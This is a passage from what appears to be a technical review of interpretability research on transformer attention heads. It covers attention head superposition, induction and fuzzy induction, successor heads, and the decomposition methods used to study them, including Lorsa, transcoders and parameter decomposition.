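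Sparse OV matrices keep these errors rare because most of them write nothing to most output numbers. If every matrix wrote to every number, each output would contain interference from all four other computations. This fits Anthropic's finding that superposition tended not to appear when the OV matrices were dense.

The toy model is given the correct attention patterns, so it never has to compute them from queries and keys. Its heads can also have negative attention weights, which a softmax rules out. The experiment therefore shows that two heads can perform five computations, but not that training a real attention layer would produce this arrangement.

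### Heads that cancel each other

A single head can't favour both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also favouring errors such as "keep … in bay". Anthropic's first example, in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), used one-layer models that computed their own attention and were trained on artificial token sequences with many such conflicting patterns. When there were more patterns than heads, each pattern involved at least two heads.

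Two months later, the researchers worked out how a simpler model with two heads solves the task. In terms of the example, the first head attends from the current word to itself. It raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", whether or not "keep" is present. The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and then adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current word and subtracts whatever the first head added, so the prediction remains only when "keep" is present.

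Two heads can handle a large number of conflicting patterns this way without error. Trained models divide the roles less neatly, with each head taking the first role for some patterns and the second for others. In *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Anthropic's researchers say they are no longer certain that "attention head superposition" is the best description. The two heads depend on each other, but once the rule is known, each has a clear role.

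A similar problem affected *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, an online post about a task in which the answer depends on which two tokens appear earlier in the text. Each head raises the scores of several answers, and only the correct answer gets a large boost from both. If each pattern like "keep … in mind" counts as a separate rule, the task needs ten rules, which seems like too many for two heads. A commenter objected that such patterns are not the natural units of a one-layer model. One author replied that they were much less impressed by the work in retrospect, largely for this reason, though they still found some of the behaviour interesting.

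Whether a layer has more computations than heads thus depends on how one counts computations. It may also depend on what a head can do. *Gated Attention Blocks*, another online post, describes an attention block with an extra gate on each head's QK circuit. When trained to imitate toy models of the "keep … in mind" kind, the block could use a separate head for each pattern.

### Limiting each feature to one head

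Jermyn and colleagues used their multitoken transcoders to look for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. Each feature in these transcoders moves information with a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They also trained transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. If every computation belonged to one head, these restricted transcoders should perform almost as well as the others.

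At the same reconstruction error, the limited transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features per token (L0) as the ordinary ones. Their features also looked worse, since they linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. The researchers treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

The higher L0 could have a simpler cause. Suppose two heads attend from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and copy the surname. An ordinary transcoder can describe this with one feature that uses both heads, whereas the limited version needs a feature for each. This doubles L0, even though both heads do the same recognisable job.

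Duplication doesn't easily explain why features limited to one head were harder to interpret, since a feature tied to one of two identical heads should be as clear as a feature tied to both. A head with several unrelated functions could explain it. A feature that can use only that head also follows the head's attention to tokens unrelated to the feature, while a transcoder with access to other heads can subtract some of that attention. The comparison is good evidence that combinations of heads describe the layer better than single heads do, but weaker evidence that the layer has more computations than heads.

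### Values from two layers

A computation could also be spread over heads in different layers. To test this, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of all the heads in layers 4 and 10 of the same model, where the clearest induction heads were. They trained one SAE on each layer and a third on both together.

The researchers compared the joint SAE with the two single-layer SAEs by adding up the single-layer SAEs' L0 and combining their errors into one figure. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features for the same error. At the same L0, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower, where reconstructing nothing gives an error of roughly 1. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

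The result shows that the two layers have much information in common, which is less surprising than a shared computation. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so the values in both layers can encode that a token is "Potter". Two separate SAEs each need a "Potter" feature, while a joint SAE needs only one. If all the features were common to both layers, this alone would halve L0. Value vectors also hold whatever a head could move from a token, whether or not any later token attends to it. Finding the same feature in both layers therefore doesn't show that their heads work together to move it.

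Still, the result matters for methods that decompose one layer at a time, since they would count a computation spread over two layers as two separate components. He and colleagues list this among the limits of Lorsa and suggest a version that covers several layers.

### Counting the heads behind a Lorsa head

He and colleagues measured how many original heads contribute to each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. They expressed the original heads' outputs in terms of the Lorsa heads' outputs and averaged the results over more than a million tokens. The contributions to each Lorsa head add up to about 1. They then counted the fewest original heads whose contributions together exceed 90%.

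If four heads contribute 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, for instance, the first two make up only 85%, so the count is three. The Lorsa heads had the following counts, with no clear trend from layer to layer:

| Original heads needed for 90% | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| more than 3 | about 1/8 |

The paper's main text says that about 25% of the components extend over several heads, but by this criterion about half do. The 25% figure would match a requirement of at least three heads, although the paper does not state one.

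The criterion is easy to meet. A Lorsa head that gets 85% of its output from one original head and 15% from another counts as spread over two. Even an equal split does not necessarily involve hidden computation. One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M responds to repetitions of "you" and draws almost equally on two original heads, both of which are induction heads on their own.

Lorsa, SAEs and multitoken transcoders also tend to merge the outputs of heads that write in the same direction, regardless of what each head does. This makes them useful for finding candidates for attention superposition, but confirming a candidate still requires examining the original heads.

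### Attention to recent tokens

Parameter decomposition offers the most detailed case, partly because Bushnaq and colleagues tested it by changing the original model. In the second layer of their four-layer model, one of the six heads is a typical previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly.

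One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent appear to cause this in all of these heads. Each has the largest weights of its kind in the layer. The query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in the previous-token head, but also have substantial weights in other heads.

A pair of subcomponents that is nearly always active can't distinguish one word from another, but it can distinguish distances, because rotary position encoding makes their interaction strength depend on how far apart the tokens are. Suppose the query subcomponent always has an activation of 2 and the key subcomponent always has an activation of 3. If their interaction strength in some head is 1 for neighbouring tokens, 0.3 at a distance of two and −0.1 at a distance of ten, the pair adds 6, 1.8 and −0.6 to the attention scores. The head then favours recent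 tokens, whatever they are. The real pair behaves this way in several heads, where its interaction is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative at longer ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first ablated query subcomponents one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other had no distinguishable effect. Because the pair's query subcomponent also interacts with other keys, they then subtracted only the pair's own contribution from the attention scores on sample texts. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

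This is strong evidence that the pair is responsible for the behaviour in several heads, but it doesn't show that the heads perform a single computation together. Suppose six heads each use a signal present at every token to favour recent positions. Six subcomponents that all read the same direction add up to one rank-one matrix, so VPD can store them as a single subcomponent. Its loss also penalises one subcomponent that matters at every token less than it penalises six. VPD could therefore group six independent previous-token mechanisms into one pair.

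### What the heads move from recent tokens

If the heads were copies of each other, they would also move the same information. Each head can read from at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions and write to at most 128. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much these subspaces overlap between heads, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary more. They compared the overlaps with those of random matrices and left out the one head with little previous-token behaviour.

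The subspaces that the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones would or slightly less, and those they write to about as much or slightly more. The differences were small, and the researchers describe the evidence as weak, but there was no sign of the large overlap that copies would produce.

The researchers suggest that several heads together can read more about recent tokens than one head could. Five heads could move up to 640 dimensions from the same token. The heads would then share a rule for where to attend but divide up the information, and each could still be described separately. For example, one might carry grammatical information about the previous token and another its meaning, though nobody has identified what these heads carry.

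### Attention to punctuation

The query subcomponent that helps heads attend to recent tokens also interacts with a key subcomponent for syntax boundaries, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and sometimes to words such as "the" and "and". The key subcomponent matters at 16% of tokens. The query subcomponent is always active, so the pair's effect on attention depends on whether the text contains a boundary at a suitable distance.

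The suitable distance varies from head to head:

| Head in the second layer | Attention to syntax boundaries |
|---|---|
| First and sixth | a few tokens back |
| Second (the previous-token head) | mainly from a boundary token to itself |
| Third | slight, and only very close by |
| Fourth | less clear; apparently certain boundary tokens, usually nearby |
| Fifth | many tokens back |

Together, the heads cover a wider range of distances than any one of them. The previous-token head also takes part, so it has at least two behaviours, and both involve other heads. The fourth head has the least clear role here, and it is also the main head in the detector for "it is" and "there is".

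The evidence is weaker than for attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on interaction strengths and on attention patterns in sample texts, and they report no ablation of the boundary key. Ablating the query subcomponent wouldn't help isolate this behaviour, since it also removes attention to recent tokens. As before, the heads read from subspaces that are not very similar and write to subspaces that are somewhat more similar than random ones. The information could help the model close a bracket or continue a bulleted list, but the researchers did not trace how later layers use it.

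### What would count as a confirmed example

In May 2026, a month after Bushnaq and colleagues published these results, Luger and colleagues still had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of an attention computation spread over several heads. A year earlier, Jermyn and colleagues had reported significant evidence of attention superposition. The two papers share three authors, including Jermyn and Luger. Their statements are compatible because the earlier evidence averages over many features and doesn't show how heads share any particular computation.

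Luger and colleagues would like to see two kinds of example, one of which is a behaviour that becomes clear only when a few heads are viewed together. They exclude the heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 decide when to break a line, because each can be interpreted separately even though together they produce a complex behaviour.

The other is a behaviour hidden in the weak responses of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it responds strongly. Earlier work found a feature for Hebrew text hidden among neurons in this way. In attention, twenty heads might each put 5% of their attention on the opening quotation mark when a quotation is about to end. If they all wrote in the same direction, their combined effect could equal that of one head with all its attention there, but the behaviour would never appear among the examples where any of the heads responds most strongly.

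By these standards, attention to recent tokens in VPD's model doesn't qualify. The researchers identified the previous-token head from its average attention alone, and the same plot showed the behaviour in other heads. Attention to punctuation comes closer to qualifying, since it mixes with other behaviours in each head and has no clear form in one head. But for most of the heads, the researchers could identify the distance at which each one attends to a boundary.

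Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They describe these behaviours as distributed across heads and reserve "superposition" for layers with more computations than the heads they are distributed across, which they say might not happen in general. The same evidence of shared work can come from quite different arrangements:

| What the heads do | Example | Can each head be described separately? | Superposition? |
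|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same job | two heads that both copy "Potter" | yes | no |
| Attend by the same rule but move different information | probably the heads that attend to recent tokens | yes | no |
| Cancel each other unless a condition holds | the toy model of "keep … in mind" | yes, once the rule is known | doubtful |
| Share more computations than there are heads | five computations in two heads | no | yes |

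Counting the computations in VPD's layer wouldn't settle the matter, because many of its 720 pairs of query and key subcomponents barely interact, and several may belong to one behaviour. Luger and colleagues' standard doesn't require counting, but it depends on what researchers already understand. For example, the two heads in the "keep … in mind" model would have seemed to meet that standard until Anthropic worked out the rule.

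The small transformers in *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* come closer to the first kind of example, although they don't process language. The correct result of each independent calculation in their task determines only the heads' total contribution. If a calculation needs weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 on the last three tokens, one head can supply 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 while another supplies 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The summed weights decline steadily, but the second head's largest weight is on the middle token.

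Many other divisions would give the same total. Which one a model learns depends on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training. The researchers knew which part of the residual stream each calculation uses, so they could add up the heads' contributions to that part. In a language model they would first have to guess which part to examine, and if they couldn't interpret a head, they might have chosen the wrong part.

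## What the methods find in induction heads

In induction, a model continues a second "A" with "B" when "A B" has appeared earlier in the text. The well-known explanation is a two-step circuit of two heads in different layers, each with a clear role. Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues made a wider case for it a year later in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Newer methods largely confirm the two steps but change the account of what counts as a match and what the second head copies.

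### The two-step circuit

Take "Harry Potter put down his wand. Harry" again. In the first step, a previous-token head at "Potter" attends to the first "Harry" and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. If $x_H$ and $x_P$ are the vectors of the two tokens and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is this head's OV circuit, the position now holds

$$x_P + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_H$$

The second term is a record that the previous token was "Harry". The head also leaves a record of "Potter" at "put" and of "put" at "down".

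In the second step, an induction head in a later layer compares the second "Harry" with every earlier position. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, its score for "Potter" is

$$s = x_H^\top W_{QK}\, x_P \;+\; x_H^\top M\, x_H, \qquad M = W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$$

The first term compares "Harry" with "Potter" itself, which is irrelevant to induction. The second compares "Harry" with the record, stored at "Potter", of the token before it. At "put", the second term would be $x_H^\top M\, x_P$, because the token before "put" is "Potter". Induction therefore needs a matrix $M$ that gives a high value when both tokens are the same and a low one otherwise. If the total score were 6 for "Potter" and 0 for the other seven tokens, "Potter" would get about 98% of the attention. The head's OV circuit then copies "Potter" to the end of the text and makes it more likely to come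 next.

### Evidence for the circuit

The simplest evidence for induction heads is their attention patterns. These heads often attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, or to the first token if the current one is new to the text. In the online post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers looked for induction heads using attention patterns on the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" and found two candidates in one layer.

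Repeated strings of random tokens are a stricter test, because general knowledge of language doesn't help the model predict the next token. A head's induction score is its average attention, on these strings, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues used this score to find that induction heads appear during an abrupt change early in training. They argued from this finding, ablations and changes to the architecture that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Their causal evidence is strongest for small models without MLPs, and their evidence for larger models is mostly correlational.

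These tests show that real heads follow the rule when tokens repeat exactly. They don't explain why one model has many heads with high induction scores, or what those heads do when nothing repeats exactly.

### Standard and long-prefix induction

GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5, which looked redundant. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten attention-output features most closely tied to each head. The features for head 5.1 were mostly active where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, as in "A B C … A B", which the model should continue with "C".

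The longer match helps when a single token is ambiguous. Suppose a text contains "said Harry Potter" and "when Harry left", and ends with "said Harry". Standard induction matches only "Harry", so "Potter" and "left" are equally good candidates. Long-prefix induction also matches "said", which favours "Potter".

Kissane and colleagues checked this on the original heads, without the SAE. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7 when only one token matched. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with two or more. They then took real passages with long matches and replaced one token, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

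This is strong evidence that the two heads do different jobs. It also shows that researchers can use an SAE to correct the description of a head without splitting the head into parts. Other models may not divide the work this way. Kissane and colleagues cite an earlier study of a two-layer model that found long-prefix induction in both heads it examined. Their own study also doesn't explain the QK circuit. Head 5.1 needs information about at least two previous tokens, so a record of one isn't enough, and the SAE doesn't show where the rest of the information comes from.

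### The "Aunt Sally" example

Claude Haiku 3.5 continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". According to the original account of induction heads, the second "Aunt" should match information stored at "Sally" that the token before "Sally" was "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to find out what the heads actually match.

A small set of heads carries information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Two kinds of feature interaction stand out in these heads' scores. One raises the score of any name, and the other raises that of names of aunts and uncles. Neither requires the exact word "Aunt" to have come before.

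In the "Aunt Mary Sue" text, a more literal match on "Mary" adds to the one on aunts and uncles and to a general preference for names. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue, Uncle Bob and a friend called Anna, and now reads "Aunt Mary". With invented contributions, a head that had to choose among three of the names would divide its attention like this:

| Attended token | Comes after "Mary" | Names an aunt or uncle | Is a name | Score | Attention |
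|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sue" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 95% |
| "Bob" | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| "Anna" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |

The category narrows the choice to relatives, but "Sue" and "Bob" would still tie without the literal match, which picks out the right one. The original "Aunt Sally" text has only one relative, so the category is enough.

To test the category match, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They did this only inside the QK circuits of the heads they had identified, so the heads could still copy the same information if they attended to "Sally". The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally", so it evidently still had the information that an aunt's name came next, but not which name. This is good evidence that the category match is necessary for predicting "Sally" in this text.

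The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. The original circuit needs only one induction head, but here many heads can apparently substitute for each other.

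The first step of the circuit also seems to differ from the original account, in which a previous-token head attends one position back regardless of the words involved. Here, a group of heads moves information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, where the model then represents that the previous token was "Aunt". The attention scores of these heads come mainly from an interaction between "first name" features at "Sally" and features at "Aunt" for a title before a name. But Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, so the heads may combine a preference for titles with a preference for the previous token.

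### Matching words that rhyme

Luger and colleagues found an even looser match in a middle-layer head of the same model. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't occurred before, so this can't be literal induction.

QK attributions show that the head matches by sound. A query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the corresponding pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". The OV circuit works as it would in literal induction. It reads that the attended token is a line break and makes a line break more likely to come next.

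This head also does literal induction, for instance when "I'm" occurs twice. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. They call these behaviours fuzzy induction. Induction heads in early layers often copy after exact matches, while those in middle layers match more loosely.

The induction score misses fuzzy induction because it counts only attention after identical tokens. A head that matched only rhymes would score close to zero, so a list of induction heads based on this score would leave it out even though it follows the same two-step rule. However, the evidence for the rhyming head comes from a detailed look at individual examples, which doesn't show how much of the head's attention on ordinary text is explained by rhyme matching.

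### Copying meanings and parts of words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that language models have two ways of copying. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the original account, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. Similarly, a person can copy "windowpane" letter by letter or read the word and write it down as a whole, but only the first way works for a meaningless string of letters.

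Patching the outputs of concept induction heads showed that they write representations of words that do not depend on the language, which the model uses when it translates. For example, a concept head that attends to "window" could help a model write the French "fenêtre". Ablating the token induction heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The meaning evidently still reached the output, so the two kinds of head can work independently.

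In the conference version of their Lorsa paper, He and colleagues describe subtoken induction heads, which work with characters instead of whole tokens. These heads help when the same text is tokenised differently in different places, as when a name may be one token in one place and several in another. In one example from the paper, "Marion" appears earlier in the text as one token, the current token is "M", and the head predicts "arion".

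The original circuit would fail on this text for two reasons. The token "M" hasn't occurred before, so there is no record for it to match. And even if the head attended to "Marion", copying that token would produce "MMarion". The head needs information about the spelling of "Marion" and has to write only the missing part. So unlike the rhyming head, it departs from literal induction in what it outputs as well as in what it matches.

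### Induction for particular words

Most of the other induction components that Lorsa finds are narrower. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues list Lorsa heads for induction on "ve" (as in "I've"), last names and abbreviations. They also list one for induction after "and" or "with" and one for Italian text. The last-name head has a single output direction, so it can signal that a surname should come next but not which one.

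The Lorsa head studied in most detail is one for "you". If a text contains "thank you" and later "thank", this head attends to the earlier "you" and makes "you" more likely to come next. Its query side depends mainly on features for the current token, and its key side depends on features for the previous token and on a feature for "you" itself. The matching tokens include "thank", "with" and "do". Because the head matches many tokens but has a narrow output, it appears to be one part of a more general operation that has been divided by output.

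The "you" component draws almost equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7, although head 5.0 contributed far more to induction than any other head in the model. In path patching tests, it scored 4.00, compared with 0.62 for head 5.7. If head 5.7 were just a weaker copy of head 5.0, its share of the component should be much smaller. The two heads may specialise in different words, but a head's effect on predictions isn't directly comparable with its share of a Lorsa head's output.

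The induction features that Kissane and colleagues found in GELU-2L are similarly narrow. Their "board" feature is also sensitive to competing predictions, which a simple rule about repeated tokens would ignore. In a million tokens of text, they found 68 cases where "board" had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token but the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right continuation in any of them, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for another token.

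QK diagonalization pairs query features with key features, so it divides induction by what a head matches rather than by what it outputs. Jermyn and colleagues found pairs for induction on surnames, on syllables in words that begin with "C" or "K", and on words for spatial directions. Many of these pairs were more complex than a match between identical tokens. They are also evidence for looser matching, from a method that doesn't examine what a head writes.

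### The circuit in a toy model

Parameter decomposition has recovered both steps of the circuit at once, though only in a toy model. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each input was a string of random tokens with a special marker at a random position and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. For "7 3 # 9 4 2 #", the right answer is 9.

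They decomposed the model with the stochastic method from 2025, but added a small attention network so that a subcomponent's importance can depend on other positions. Otherwise, both occurrences of "bank" in "by the river bank, the bank manager" would get the same importance, even if only the second one mattered. The decomposition found these subcomponents:

| Matrix | Subcomponents | Where the model needs them |
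|---|---|---|
| First head, query | 1 | at the token after the first marker |
| First head, key | 1 | at the first marker, and at some irrelevant tokens |
| First head, value | 1 | at the first marker |
| Second head, query | 1 | at the final marker |
| Second head, key | 1 | at the token after the first marker |
| Second head, value | 11 | at the token after the first marker, about 5 at a time |

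In the example, the first head attends from 9 to the marker before it and records that 9 comes after a marker. It finds the previous token by position, using a key subcomponent that makes each token's key match the position encoding of the next token. When Christensen and Smith left the position encoding out of the query at the token equivalent to 9, attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The second head then attends from the final marker to 9 and copies it.

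The second value matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to convey which of 128 tokens came after the marker. A single direction would not distinguish them reliably. There are 462 ways to choose 5 active subcomponents out of 11, which is more than enough for 128 tokens even if only the choice of subcomponents mattered. An SAE with one induction feature per token would need 128 features to convey the same information.

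The subcomponents sum almost exactly to the original weights, and the important ones alone reproduce the model's predictions almost perfectly. The important ones also closely reproduce the second head's attention pattern, with a KL divergence of 0.002 from the original, but for the first head the divergence is 0.385. This is likely because the training used only the final prediction, so the first head's attention at most positions doesn't affect the result. The decomposition is therefore a good account of how the model solves the task, but not of everything its first head does.

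Matching is also much easier here than in ordinary text, where almost any token can be the one that repeats. The marker here is always the same token, so the second head needs only one query direction and one key direction to match it.

### One matching operation or many narrow ones

The original account describes induction as one operation that works for all tokens, while Lorsa, SAEs and QK diagonalization break it into hundreds or thousands of narrow ones. Both descriptions can fit the same attention pattern, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler and predicts more.

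Head 5.5 in GPT-2 Small works on random strings, which is good evidence that it performs a single operation. The strings repeat tokens in combinations that are unlikely to have appeared in training, so the head can't rely on a separate rule for each familiar pair, such as "Harry" and "Potter". A separate match for each token would also work on these strings, but it is implausible because $M$ has a rank of at most 64, so about 50,000 tokens have to share its directions.

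Two dimensions can be enough for each of three tokens to match itself best. Suppose "Harry" is (1, 0), "Ron" is (0, 1) and "Hermione" is (0.7, 0.7), and $M$ leaves every vector unchanged. "Hermione" then scores 0.98 with itself and 0.7 with each of the others, while "Harry" and "Ron" score 1 with themselves and 0 with each other. But if $M$ kept only the first dimension, "Ron" would score 0 even with itself. If it kept only the sum of the two numbers, "Harry" and "Ron" would match each other as strongly as they match themselves.

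Results from the decompositions support the same view. Lorsa works badly with low-dimensional queries and keys, and He and colleagues suggest that induction may be one reason, since it has to match many different previous tokens. In the multitoken transcoders that Jermyn and colleagues trained, induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical head loadings. Such features move different information with the same attention pattern, as expected if a single operation can copy many things. The poor fit of rank-one pairs in QK diagonalization is also consistent with this view.

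A single operation could explain some of the looser matches. In the example above, "Hermione" partly matches "Harry" because their vectors are similar. If "aunt" and "uncle" also have similar vectors, a head that matches the current token against earlier ones would partly match them too. Which words match would depend on which similarities the head's QK circuit preserves.

The argument for listing separate matches is that researchers can predict very little from "attend to whatever followed something similar" without knowing which similarities count. A head that matches rhymes may not match opposites. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" text, a researcher who lists the matches on "Mary" and on aunts and uncles separately can predict what would happen if the text mentioned an uncle or a second person called Mary. Knowing only that the head is an induction head isn't enough to predict this. Separate matches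 are also easier to test, as Kamath and colleagues did when they weakened only the features for aunts and uncles.

Literal induction is better described as one high-rank match. Its division into "you", "ve" and "board" mostly reflects the single output direction of each SAE feature and Lorsa head. The uneven contributions of heads 5.0 and 5.7 are the main evidence against treating these divisions purely as a product of the method. For fuzzy induction in middle layers, a short list of matches is more informative, even if they all belong to the same QK circuit. These matches needn't have rank one. A match on kinship, for example, may need several dimensions to distinguish aunts from cousins, and a method that breaks it into single directions would split one match into several, as it does with literal induction, though on a smaller scale.

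## What the methods find in successor heads and attention sinks

An induction head usually copies the token it attends to. A successor head turns that token into the next item in a series, largely through its OV circuit. When a head attends to a sink, its OV circuit may output almost nothing. Producing successors and attending to sinks both occur in heads that also do other things.

### The test for a successor head

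Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identify these heads from their weights. They pass a token's embedding $e_t$ through the model's first MLP layer and calculate what the head would add to the score of every possible next token if it attended only to $t$:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(e_t)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day, the head passes the test on "Monday". The test covers eight series: numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and the full and abbreviated names of days and months. A head counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of all these tokens.

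The test compares only tokens from the same series, so a head could pass on "Monday" even if it raises "March" more than "Tuesday". The test also leaves out the QK circuit, so a head that never attends to a day could still pass.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), the heads emerge at similar points in the training of Pythia models of different sizes.

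### Position and series

One head can handle eight series partly because the model represents an item's position separately from the series it belongs to. Gould and colleagues learned two linear maps for Pythia-1.4B, one that extracts the position and one that extracts the series. For example, adding the position of "February" to the series of "Monday" should give "Tuesday", the second day. On pairs held out from training, the combined vector always corresponded to the right token. The method also worked for the positions of Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, except for I, V and X, which are also ordinary letters.

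However, the successor head did not always produce the right successor from these combined vectors. The two maps therefore capture how the model represents the items better than they capture what the head reads.

The researchers used an SAE trained on the output of the first MLP layer to find, for each number, the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor. Numbers with the same last digit usually shared this feature. For example, "2", "32" and "172" share one that is also present in "February", "second" and "twelve". The researchers checked this without the SAE by training a linear classifier to identify the last digit of numerals. It was right for 94 of 102 items from the other series.

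Subtracting the last-digit feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth". Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, as long as the new digit was larger than the old one. They worked much less often when the new digit was smaller, and they failed for days and letters. The head's weights generally favour later items over earlier ones, but the last-digit features don't have this bias, so the head must also use other information about numbers.

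### The same head on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues then examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text. They replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average and sorted the predictions that got worse. They did this both by counting the predictions where this head helped the correct token more than any other head did and by adding up how much the head reduced the loss.

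| What the head helped to predict | Share of predictions where it helped most | Share of the loss it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| The successor of an attended item | 43% | 38% |
| An acronym | 24% | 11% |
| A later item that is not the successor | 19% | 11% |
| A copy of an earlier token | almost none | 12% |
| Something else | 14% | 29% |

In the acronym cases, the head might attend to "Defense" and help predict "OSD". In the third row, which shows what the researchers call greater-than behaviour, it might attend to "first" and help predict "third".

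Succession is the largest category but accounts for less than half of the head's effect by either measure. The greater-than cases may not be a separate function, because the weights that raise "second" after "first" also raise "third", though less. Acronyms are harder to explain as a side effect of counting, so they are better evidence that the head is polysemantic. The copying figure is less reliable because it counts any correct token that occurred earlier and was among the five most-attended tokens. Common words sometimes meet this condition by chance.

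### Splitting succession by factor

Anthropic repeated the weight test on an 18-layer model in September 2024, in a short note called *Investigating successor heads*. The best head passed for about 80% of the tokens and the next best for about 60%. When the second head was wrong, it mostly produced an item of a similar kind, such as another day or month.

These partial successes suggested that heads might share smaller parts. The researchers made a table for each head showing how much each attended item raised every other item. They applied independent component analysis (ICA), which expresses each head's table as a weighted sum of a few component tables, with weights that are as statistically independent as possible. One component moves an item to the next position but only partly preserves the series, so "1" leads to "2", "two" and "second". Another preserves the category but not the position.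 A third copies the item.

In an idealised example of how two of them can work together, the attended token is "2". The succession component adds 1 to the scores of "3" and "March", and the category component adds 1 to the scores of "3" and "7". A head that combines twice the succession component with the category component adds 3 to the score of "3", 2 to "March" and 1 to "7". The correct answer, "3", gets the highest score, although neither component identifies it alone. This fits the separation of position and series that Gould and colleagues had found.

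To check that the heads matter when the model runs, the researchers ablated each head in turn on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The three heads with the most weight on the succession component ranked first, third and fifth by how much ablating them lowered the score of the correct next item. The heads ranked second and fourth were in much earlier layers and may supply information that the later heads need. A faster, gradient-based estimate of each head's importance gave the same top head but otherwise matched the other methods poorly.

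### Splitting succession by output

Lorsa also separates succession from other functions. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found a Lorsa head, 6.2814, that attends to the previous number in a text and helps predict the next. It is separate from the three Lorsa heads for abbreviations in parentheses, which are in the same layer. In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, succession and acronyms share one original head. The Pythia-160M result doesn't show that Lorsa has split a single head, because components in one layer can come from different original heads.

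A Lorsa head has only one output direction, and the attended number affects only the strength of its output. If head 6.2814 raises "4" more than "8" after "3", it must also do so after "7". It therefore can't be a complete successor mechanism, and other components must supply the rest. Another Lorsa head, labelled "Say 'Four'/'Five'", suggests that some of them cover only one or two words. The eight series contain 294 items, so a set with one component per item would be large. Luger and colleagues object to this kind of splitting.

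Although each component has only one output direction, Lorsa doesn't necessarily need a separate component for each item. In principle, ten components for the last digit and about twenty for the remaining digits could together identify any numeral up to 200. Lorsa represents numbers in Llama-3.1-8B by overlapping properties like these. To test whether it does the same for succession in Pythia-160M, one could count the components that respond when the model continues a list and check whether they respond to single items or to shared digits.

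ICA gives the shorter description of succession, but its tables contain only items from ordered series, so a head's acronym behaviour cannot appear in them. Lorsa covers all of a layer's output, so it can separate succession from acronyms, but it also divides succession itself. The features for position and last digit are evidence that much of succession is one operation, although the failed edits for days and letters suggest that it isn't equally uniform for every series.

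### Why a head needs somewhere to attend

A softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so they can't all be zero. Suppose a head that attends to apostrophes is given a text that has none, and all three available tokens get a score of −5. Each token still receives a third of the attention, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The head then adds the average of three irrelevant values to the residual stream.

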